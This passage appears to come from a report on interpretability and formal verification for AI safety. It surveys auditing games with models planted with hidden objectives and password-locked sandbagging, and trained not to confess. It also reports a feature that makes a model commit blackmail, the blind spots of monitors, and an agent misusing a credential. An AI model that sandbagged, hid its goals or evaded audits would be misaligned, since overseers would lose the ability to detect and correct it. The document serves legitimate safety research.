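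The trained model did better in a test on geography. Researchers used a probe to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name. The probe accounted for about 45% of the variation using only the numbers that represent the name before the first layer, and about 38% after those numbers had passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layers, so this model had learned some geography. But a researcher who compared the probe's results only with guessing would have credited the layers with much information that was already in the input.

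Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied the same idea to the autoencoders themselves in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. When the researchers used the features to edit what a model said, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. A high score on such tests therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

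A random baseline rules out explanations that the method would have produced for any network. It doesn't show whether the trained network uses what the probe found.

### Predicting what has not happened yet

Google's model Gemma 3 27B made a mistake about a short piece of code. The function randomNum(max, min) picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9.

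One explanation for Gemma getting the range wrong is that it relied on the names "max" and "min" instead of doing the arithmetic. If so, changing the names should prevent the mistake. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that tried this. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

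The system finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, proposes a cause, and runs 5 to 15 such experiments. Each investigation costs about $1–2. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results of the edits, not the system's written explanations, because many of those are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

Requiring an explanation to predict new cases rules out explanations that only describe the cases people already had. This check is demanding, and some researchers use an automatic score instead. Natural-language autoencoders, for example, consist of two models. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description seems accurate.

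Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no score for how well an activation is rebuilt from its explanation can guarantee that the explanation is true. The two models only have to agree with each other about what words mean. If both used "guilty" for innocent and "innocent" for guilty, they would rebuild the activation just as well, but the explanation would mislead human readers. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the score also doesn't penalise a false addition if the rebuilt activation stays the same. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on auditing tasks, such as catching a model that had made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every task early in training, but could get worse on some tasks later.

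### Changing the supposed cause

An explanation can predict a model's behavior well but name the wrong cause, because that cause usually occurs together with the real one. To tell the two apart, researchers change the supposed cause inside the model and keep the input the same.

When Goel and colleagues asked a Claude model what colour grass is, two features for "green" became active. Both responded to similar texts, and both seemed to promote green-related words. Turning down one changed the answer to "Red", but turning down the other had no effect. The second feature was for the codes that programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green and turned this feature down, the model gave the code for blue.

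Labels are a poor guide to which feature matters. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features, each with one feature that changed the model's answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it could also see which later features each candidate fed into.

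Mixing up features that seem alike could matter in a safety audit. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to be about desperation. In one blackmail scenario, Haiku normally recognises that it is being tested and refuses to take part. Only one of the features made it commit blackmail when researchers turned it up, and a monitor that tracked only the others would have missed it.

Intervention rules out features that are present but play no part in the model's behaviour, though its results can mislead. A change in behaviour may only reflect damage to the model, which researchers can check for by making an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Removing a real cause may also have no visible effect, because other parts of the network can compensate.

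### Looking for a rival

Because of that second problem, two incompatible explanations can also both fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of a network with one true-or-false input, X. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is true if A or B is true.

Someone who switches off part B finds that part A alone reproduces the network's output every time, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Someone else switches off A and reaches the same conclusion about B. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if a researcher forces A to be true when X is false, the network outputs true, whereas the B-only explanation predicts false. Forcing B to be true refutes the A-only explanation in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both parts.

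If the output were a harmful action, an engineer who believed the A-only explanation might remove A, and the harm would continue through B.

Real networks have this problem too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit. Many different circuits could compute the function on their own, and the neurons in a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the intermediate steps, and the network matched both perfectly, each in more than one place.

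Some philosophers of the field think there is still one correct explanation of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a faithful explanation has to match the network's internal steps as well as its outputs. This standard is sensible, but the exclusive-or network shows that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests for it. Even if a network runs only one algorithm, researchers need evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives.

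Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. For safety, having several explanations is fine as long as they agree about the cases that matter. If one explanation predicts that a model will refuse a request and another predicts that it won't, someone has to test that case, or one like it, before relying on either.

### Finding what is missing

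An explanation can pass all these checks and still cover only part of what a network does. To measure how much sparse autoencoders miss, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and others very rare, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best type recovered 43%.

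They found the common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, because their training minimizes average error, and a feature that is almost never active adds almost nothing to it. An explanation with an excellent score could therefore omit a feature that becomes active only when a model detects a chance to escape supervision.

Researchers can look for what an explanation omits by studying the part of the activations it fails to reproduce and by searching for inputs where its predictions are wrong. Finding no omissions rules out only those the search would have caught. To learn how good a search is, researchers need to test it on a model where someone already knows what it should find.

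### Hiding a flaw and sending in the auditors

Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model, usually by giving an ordinary model some extra training, and ask people or AI agents who don't know the flaw to find it. They call the flawed model a "model organism", by analogy with laboratory mice.

In 2025, Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, which automatically grades answers during training. Three of four teams of auditors found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The auditors used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the features that auditors examined with revealing the objective.

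UK AISI made its auditors' job much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as using too many double negatives. Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, vary the prompts and probe the activations. They could also compare the models with a weaker one they knew to be honest.

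The auditors classified one model out of five correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. Their probes had correctly detected deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered the probes, so the auditors didn't know when to trust them.

With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance. It sometimes improved honest models too, which made it better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Five models are too few to estimate a success rate. The opposing team was also trying to keep the sandbagging from being detected, so flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find.

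Sheshadri and colleagues ran many more audits with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

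With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many openings of texts, which the model under investigation then continued. These continuations often revealed what the model had learned, without the tool looking inside it. On the models that were easiest to audit, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. These tools made almost no difference on some harder models, and they lowered success by three or four percentage points on the models with the toughest training against confessing.

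Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. One model was quietly hostile to AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone. With sparse autoencoders, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. With the text-continuation tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

Training a model to have a flaw may also not work. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. The paper's new auditing method, which retrains a limited part of the model, worked on all seven. The screening shows that an auditor can fail because there is hardly anything to find.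 It does not directly explain AuditBench's main success rates, which come from a larger model made by Meta.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied when looking inside a model helps an auditor predict its answers. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules, such as "yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70". Some models gave an accurate explanation of their rule, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's answers and had to predict the rest.

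When a model was honest, asking it for an explanation worked at least as well as any tool that examines its internals. When its explanation was missing or false, the best of these tools, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the answer, improved accuracy by 3–5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. So examining the internals helped only slightly in the case that matters most for safety, where the model can't be trusted to explain itself.

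### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, and an audit detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. To see how much a clean result should reassure anyone, we can compare this audit with one that detects only 30% of flaws.

| | Audit detects 80% of flaws | Audit detects 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models that pass | 20 | 70 |
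| Sound models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean audit | 20/875 = 2.3% | 70/925 = 7.6% |
| Flawed models that raise an alarm | 80 | 30 |
| Sound models that raise an alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of a flaw after an alarm | 80/125 = 64% | 30/75 = 40% |

The better audit removes more than three quarters of the risk, while the worse one removes only about a quarter. An auditor might find that the methods catch 80% of planted flaws and report a remaining risk of 2.3%. If the same methods catch only 30% of naturally arising flaws, the remaining risk is actually 7.6%, and the audit itself would not reveal the mistake.

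More audits of planted flaws would make the 80% figure more precise but wouldn't show that it applies to natural flaws. To measure the rate for natural flaws directly, researchers would need models with flaws that developed on their own and that someone knew about but the auditors didn't. But the known natural flaws are the ones someone has already found, and these are probably easier to find than the rest.

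Success also depends heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. Szablewski and colleagues taught small models harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time. The figure fell to 16.3% when the researchers passed the quirk on by training a different model on the first one's responses, and to 10.8% when they worked the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how natural flaws arise.

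The methods also worked best when auditors could compare the model with a version from before the quirk was added. Many commercial models have no suitable version for comparison.

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders on behaviour that nobody had planted, like Gemma's mistake with the random numbers. They gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it whether the edit would change the behaviour. All three tools had helped in audits of planted flaws, but here none of them made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone.

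The researchers have a plausible explanation. A planted quirk often activates a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as submarines when someone asks for a cake recipe, and an auditor will notice that. Gemma's mistake was caused by the names "max" and "min", which were in plain view. The tools usually detected both the names and the mistake, but almost never the link between them. The text produced by natural-language autoencoders explicitly included that link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

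This is the best evidence that detection may be worse for natural flaws, but it doesn't establish 30% or any other number. Most of the behaviours were ordinary mistakes with a cause in the prompt, and a hidden goal might look more like a planted quirk. Until there is a more precise estimate, an auditor would do better to report both 2.3% and 7.6%, with the assumption behind each, than to choose one.

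### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda argued in 2025 that many people judge interpretability and testing by different standards. They hope, as he once did, that interpretability will catch deceptive AI when testing cannot. They reason that a sufficiently clever system could say whatever its examiners want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its own thoughts. Nanda agrees that behaviour can mislead, but says they overlook equally serious problems with interpretability, whose best tools make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. He also thinks it implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

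Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough idea of "highly reliable". Suppose a clean audit had to meet a similar standard by lowering the chance of a flaw from 10% to 0.1%. With the same rate of false alarms as in the audit calculation, its methods would have to detect about 99.1% of flaws. None of the exercises with planted flaws suggests a detection rate close to that across models in general.

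Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because it may fail in different cases from the others. If two audits each detect 30% of flaws and miss them independently, passing both lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to 5.7%. If they always miss the same flaws, the chance stays at 7.6%, the same as after one audit. Reading activations is a good candidate for a second audit, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a possible test, its activations may still show that it detected one.

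An alarm from a weak audit is also more informative than a pass. In the example, an alarm from the audit that detects only 30% of flaws raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 40%, which is enough reason to investigate. The increase is this large because the false alarm rate is only 5%. UK AISI's auditors accused every honest model in their first attempt, and alarms from a method like that are useless.

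People also defend internal tools as a source of ideas that auditors can check by other means. The model that was hostile to AI regulation is a good example. But Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and found that Claude Opus could guess every cause from a description of the behaviour. To be useful in this way, a tool has to suggest causes that a sensible auditor wouldn't have thought of without it.

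Nanda would also invest in cleverer tests of behaviour. Examiners could edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have already concluded it isn't being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. He thinks such methods could help a good deal with the first very powerful systems, even if no current method would be reliable against a superintelligence. He makes one large exception to his forecast, because he does not feel able to predict what interpretability could become if many AI systems as capable as human researchers were working on it.

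## What can be proved about a system that nobody fully understands

An audit catches only some of a model's flaws, and nobody knows exactly how many it misses, whereas a proof holds for every input that its specification covers. People can prove a limit on a system's output without fully understanding the system, just as Turing could be sure that his program would return a sixteen-figure number. How much such proofs help with safety depends on which properties people can prove about which parts of an AI system.

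### Specification, model and proof

Imagine two sensors that each send a reading between 0 and 1, and a tiny network that measures how far apart the readings are:

f(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

If the readings are 0.7 and 0.2, the first part gives 0.5, the second gives 0, and the output is 0.5. The output controls a valve that bursts above 1.5, so an engineer wants a guarantee that the output never exceeds 1.5.

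A formal guarantee consists of a specification, a model and a proof. The specification here is that f never exceeds 1.5. The model describes the system and its surroundings, so it contains the formula for f and the assumption that both readings lie between 0 and 1. The proof derives the specification from the model in steps small enough for a program, called a proof checker, to confirm each one.

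The engineer doesn't have to read the proof, and probably couldn't for a large system. But running the checker doesn't show whether 1.5 is the right limit or whether real sensors stay in range. If a broken sensor sends 3 while the other sends 0, the output is 3 and the valve bursts, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Specifications can go wrong in stranger ways when AI models write them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of models that translate informal mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The testers deliberately included the false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) One model's translation made x a natural number. No natural-number power of 3 equals 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. In another study that the paper cites,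 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original mathematics.

The model of the system can be just as wrong. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a distributed database, it essentially reproduced the published description of the general algorithm behind Etcd. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across frontier AI systems, formal models scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

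Even a faithful model leaves things out, and bugs can lie in what it omits. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author ran a verified file-compression program on many unusual inputs and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things when they call a system "formally verified". Anyone who relies on such a claim has to check what the specification and the model contain.

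### Proving a limit with and without insight

The obvious way to bound the sensor network's output f is to bound each part separately. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU is at most 1. The second is also at most 1, so f is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show that the valve is safe, because the valve bursts at 1.5. It is loose because it allows x − y and y − x to both equal 1, which is impossible.

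Someone who notices that the two parts are never active at the same time can prove a tighter bound. If x is at least as large as y, the second part is zero and f is x − y, which is at most 1. Otherwise the first part is zero and f is y − x, which is also at most 1. The maximum is therefore 1, and the valve is safe.

A computer can reach the same answer mechanically by halving both ranges and bounding f on each of the four resulting squares. When both readings are below 0.5, for example, each part is at most 0.5 and the sum is at most 1. The upper bound on each of the other three squares is also 1.

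Splitting the input ranges works badly with more inputs. For example, a network might add up the disagreements between 100 pairs of sensors. Bounding every part separately gives an upper bound of 200 on the total. Halving every range gives 2²⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any computer to check. Someone who understands one pair can prove that a pair contributes at most 1, which means the total is at most 100.

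### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding shortens proofs about trained networks too. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and give the largest. Going by the dimensions in the paper, each has about 8,300 weights, far more than the 432-weight network on which ARC failed. But Gross and colleagues wanted a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy, which is easier to get than a close estimate from the weights.

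One way to prove how accurate the model is would be to run it on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million, and count the right answers. Gross told Daniel Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that this takes a minute or a minute and a half. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64, so if four numbers take a minute and a half, seven would take about nine months and eight nearly 50 years. Stopping early weakens the guarantee in proportion. If someone runs half of the sequences and the model gets them all right, they have proved only that its accuracy is at least 50%.

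To do better, the researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, and the model then copies the number that gets the most. If the sequence contains 50 and 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention. Near ties are harder, but with one 50 and three 49s, the 50 still gets slightly more than half of the total.

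The researchers turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies, which use it to different degrees. These four show the pattern:

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's division into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
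| The same, but with a cruder way of adding up two parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If one of these models is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Checking the simpler sequences takes about four million times less arithmetic than running the model on every sequence. But when a simpler sequence fails the check, the proof has to count all the mixtures that depend on it as wrong, even those the model gets right.

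The last two strategies differ in the same way as the two bounds on the sensor network. The cruder one finds the worst case for each part separately, even though the two can't happen together. The better one relies on knowing that one part hardly varies with one of its inputs, which doubles the guarantee for the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found that the more closely a model followed their simplified account of it, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee with a proof of the same length.

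Proofs give researchers a badly needed way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn any proposed mechanism into a program that calculates a worst-case bound. An explanation that leaves out something important will produce a weak bound or a long proof. Gross told Filan that he began the work to get proofs about networks, but because proofs are so hard to get, it gradually became more about measuring understanding.

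The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. A trained network contains many small leftovers that seem to do nothing and mostly cancel out. A proof must allow for the worst case unless someone can rule it out. If 10,000 leftovers each add or subtract 1 at random, their total is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. When the researchers simplified three of the model's matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless. This is why ARC prefers mechanistic estimates to proofs.

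Gross said he had found no fundamental barrier to larger proofs, and that projects he advises are trying to retrain networks to remove the noise. The proofs are still loose even for these toy models. The 95.3% guarantee allows failures on up to 4.7% of sequences, while the actual rate is 0.08%. A proof that a model causes a catastrophe less than once in a million uses would need to be several orders of magnitude tighter.

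### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Other researchers build general tools that take a network and a specification and search for either a proof that the network meets the specification or a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition in 2026, combines the two methods that worked on the sensor network. It calculates bounds layer by layer, and if the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and recalculates them for each case.

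Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the tasks that the organisers set for 13 such tools. They range widely in size:

| Network | Weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | The controller keeps the aircraft stable within a given region |
| Filter for questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | The filter classifies rewordings of a question correctly |
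| Collision-avoidance system for aircraft | 13,000 | Its advice meets set rules for given ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same when every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

The list shows what the tools attempt, and a tool scores nothing on a problem it can't finish in time. Verifiers have become much faster, though. When researchers first checked the collision-avoidance networks, some properties took days to check and others never finished. The organisers now allow 116 seconds for each check.

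The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. If only one pixel of an image can change, most of a large network's calculation is fixed and the bounds stay tight. The organisers' vision transformers, which have the same basic layout as language models, are over 1,000 times smaller than VGGNet16. To make them easier to verify, their makers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one standard component. The resulting models classify only about 60% of images correctly in a test with ten categories. An ordinary language model such as Qwen3-32B has more than 200 times as many weights as VGGNet16.

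Most of the properties are also very local. One set of tasks involves checking whether a robot would still recognise an object if its camera moved by a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs that cover every state a system can be in exist mainly for very small networks. One set of tasks of this kind, for controllers that must keep a machine out of danger, uses networks of 1,000 to 4,000 weights.

The chatbot filter comes closest to the kind of guarantee people want for a language model. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when someone asks, so one of the two filters has to recognise that question however it is worded. The researchers collected many rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around each group of lists. The tools have to prove that the filter classifies every point in the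 box as the same kind of question. But a rewording that nobody collected may fall outside the box, and the proof covers only the filter's 4,000 weights, not the language model that produced the numbers. The guarantee therefore leaves out most of the difficulty of handling language.

Verifiers can have bugs, so the organisers include problems with known answers, and they award 10 points for a right result and deduct 150 for a wrong one. They also found that rounding can affect results, because a verifier may reason about exact numbers while the real network rounds each step. A case very close to the limit can therefore pass or fail depending on the software that runs the network.

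### The case for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements set by humans, and that nothing else can guarantee control over it. They expected AI to make this feasible by finding proofs and helping to extract what a network has learned. If researchers can turn a network into ordinary code, as Michaud and colleagues did with some small networks, they can verify the code instead of reasoning about the weights.

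David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of an unacceptable effect stays below some limit.

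Critics object that nobody can write down what "harmless in the world" means. For example, a specification might require that an assistant's medical advice never injure a patient. The world model would then have to predict what a patient does after reading the advice and how the patient's body responds, and nobody has equations for either. A developer could define harm as whatever a trained classifier labels as harmful, but then the theorem would be about the classifier, another network that nobody fully understands.

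Defenders reply that they don't need a complete theory of harm, because they can start with particular dangers in a limited setting. In electricity grids, for example, engineers had written down safe limits for voltages and power flows long before anyone used neural networks there. One group of tasks in the verification competition uses limits of this kind, with networks of 4,000 to 680,000 weights. Defenders can also be cautious, using a world model that includes events that never happen and a specification that forbids some harmless actions along with all the harmful ones. Testers have the same problem, because they also have to decide what counts as a failure.

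The last reply is only partly right. A tester who sees a model do something terrible that nobody had listed can add it to the list, but a completed proof won't reveal the omission because it doesn't check for it. A rule strict enough to exclude every harmful email might also exclude nearly all useful ones.

A safety proof looks much more practical if it covers the AI's proposed actions rather than its weights. Suppose a power grid uses an AI that nobody understands to plan which switches to open, and a small verified program checks each plan against the grid's safe limits before it is carried out. The grid would stay within those limits even if the AI were mistaken or malicious, provided the checker's model of the grid is accurate and every plan goes through the checker. This works where people can state the danger in numbers and control the AI's only means of acting. Neither condition holds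 for an agent that writes software and talks to strangers on the internet.

Proofs can also save work, because engineers can build on them. Designers of one computer chip proved that its division circuit was correct in a run of seven and a half hours, which they didn't have to repeat. But chip designers still test whole chips with random inputs, because proving everything about how the parts work together is too hard. AI models also change more often than chips. Each round of training produces new weights, and a proof about the old weights may not apply to them.

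### Proofs about everything except the weights

The most impressive proofs of 2026 concern the software around AI models, and AI models wrote most of these proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.

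A fuzz test can show only that no input tried so far causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude turned a library's fuzz tests into proofs that no input under 64 MB will cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check at any of 239 places where data enters the library. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

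The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs take up about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 processor instructions needed around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One bug let certain inputs overflow a buffer in libexpat, a library for reading structured text.

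These guarantees are valuable because attackers, human or AI, often get into systems through memory errors. But even a library that ignored its input and returned an empty answer would satisfy the main specification. Proving that a program behaves correctly requires a description of correct behavior, and sometimes one already exists. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

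Theorem relied on the same advantage in an earlier project, *lf-lean*, in which AI models translated 1,276 statements from a logic textbook into Lean and proved the translations correct. The models did 97% of them without help. A program generated the specifications, since a correct translation only has to match the original. Theorem estimates that people would have needed almost three years for the whole job.

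RISC-V is also less common than x86, the instruction set in most servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86. Both projects verify the compiled program that the processor runs, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the proof.

Better software would help to contain an AI model, but it wouldn't make the model trustworthy. An agent may escape a sandbox through a memory error, and a proof can rule out such errors. But a proof that a program never crashes won't stop an agent from finding and using a valid credential, as Astra did to read Slack messages.

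After an auditor tests a set of weights, an attacker or a rogue employee could replace them or alter the output on its way to the user. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company had also started to sign all its internal token traffic, which revealed one extremely rare and harmless fault.

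The company first called this project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because a mathematical proof is only one of several ways to establish that nobody has interfered. Whatever the method, a successful check shows which weights produced an answer, but not what they will produce next. A guarantee about future outputs requires the methods of Gross and colleagues or those used in the verification competition, which currently work on far smaller networks.

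### Correct proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians had argued for decades about whether a proof is worth much if no person can follow it. In their 1979 paper *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of verifying programs. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use it in their own work. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so people could never have the same confidence in them.

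Fermat's Last Theorem shows how far machine checking has changed the way proofs are verified. Pierre de Fermat claimed around 1637 that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. It was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians spent months verifying it, much as De Millo and his colleagues would have wanted. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

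The proof has 13 million lines of Lean. According to DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, that is more than five times the size of Lean's main library of mathematics. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need about 150 days to finish it. Early attempts failed because the AI agents lost track of what they had done and repeated one another's work. The agents succeeded once they shared a record of which statements depended on which.

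De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were wrong to think that belief in a proof always depends on people reading it, because a proof checker can confirm every step. To be sure of Fermat's Last Theorem from a machine-checked proof, a mathematician needs to understand the one-line statement and the definitions behind it, and to trust a checker that many people have examined and used for other work.

But a correct proof may not explain why a theorem is true. Mathematicians came to understand why Fermat's theorem is true from Wiles's work and what others built on it. If Claude's 13 million lines had come first, they would have known that the theorem was true but still have wanted to know why. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems,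 but wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

Someone judging whether a power grid is safe doesn't need to understand a proof as well as a mathematician would want to. If the specification and the world model are right, the grid stays within its limits whether or not anyone knows why the proof works. Understanding becomes useful when something changes. An engineer who knows why the sensor network never exceeds 1 can see immediately that the limit becomes 2 if the readings can go up to 2, while one who has only a long proof and a checker's approval has to start again.

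Another argument by De Millo and his colleagues has held up better. What people want from a program begins as an informal idea, and no formal method can prove that a specification captures it. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing a specification that does capture it becomes most of the remaining work. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) attributes much of the current enthusiasm for verification to AI coding, because people poorly understand the programs that AI agents write for them. They can read the specification instead, provided it is short and they wrote it themselves.

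If AI also writes the specification, someone still has to check that it matches what people intended. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which some AI-written specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs and some rejected correct ones. Other AI models that judged these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

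## Whether AI can do the understanding on our behalf

People let AI models judge specifications, even though the models miss some faults, because there is more to check than people can read. The models themselves also contain more than people can check. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B would take one person about 130 working years.

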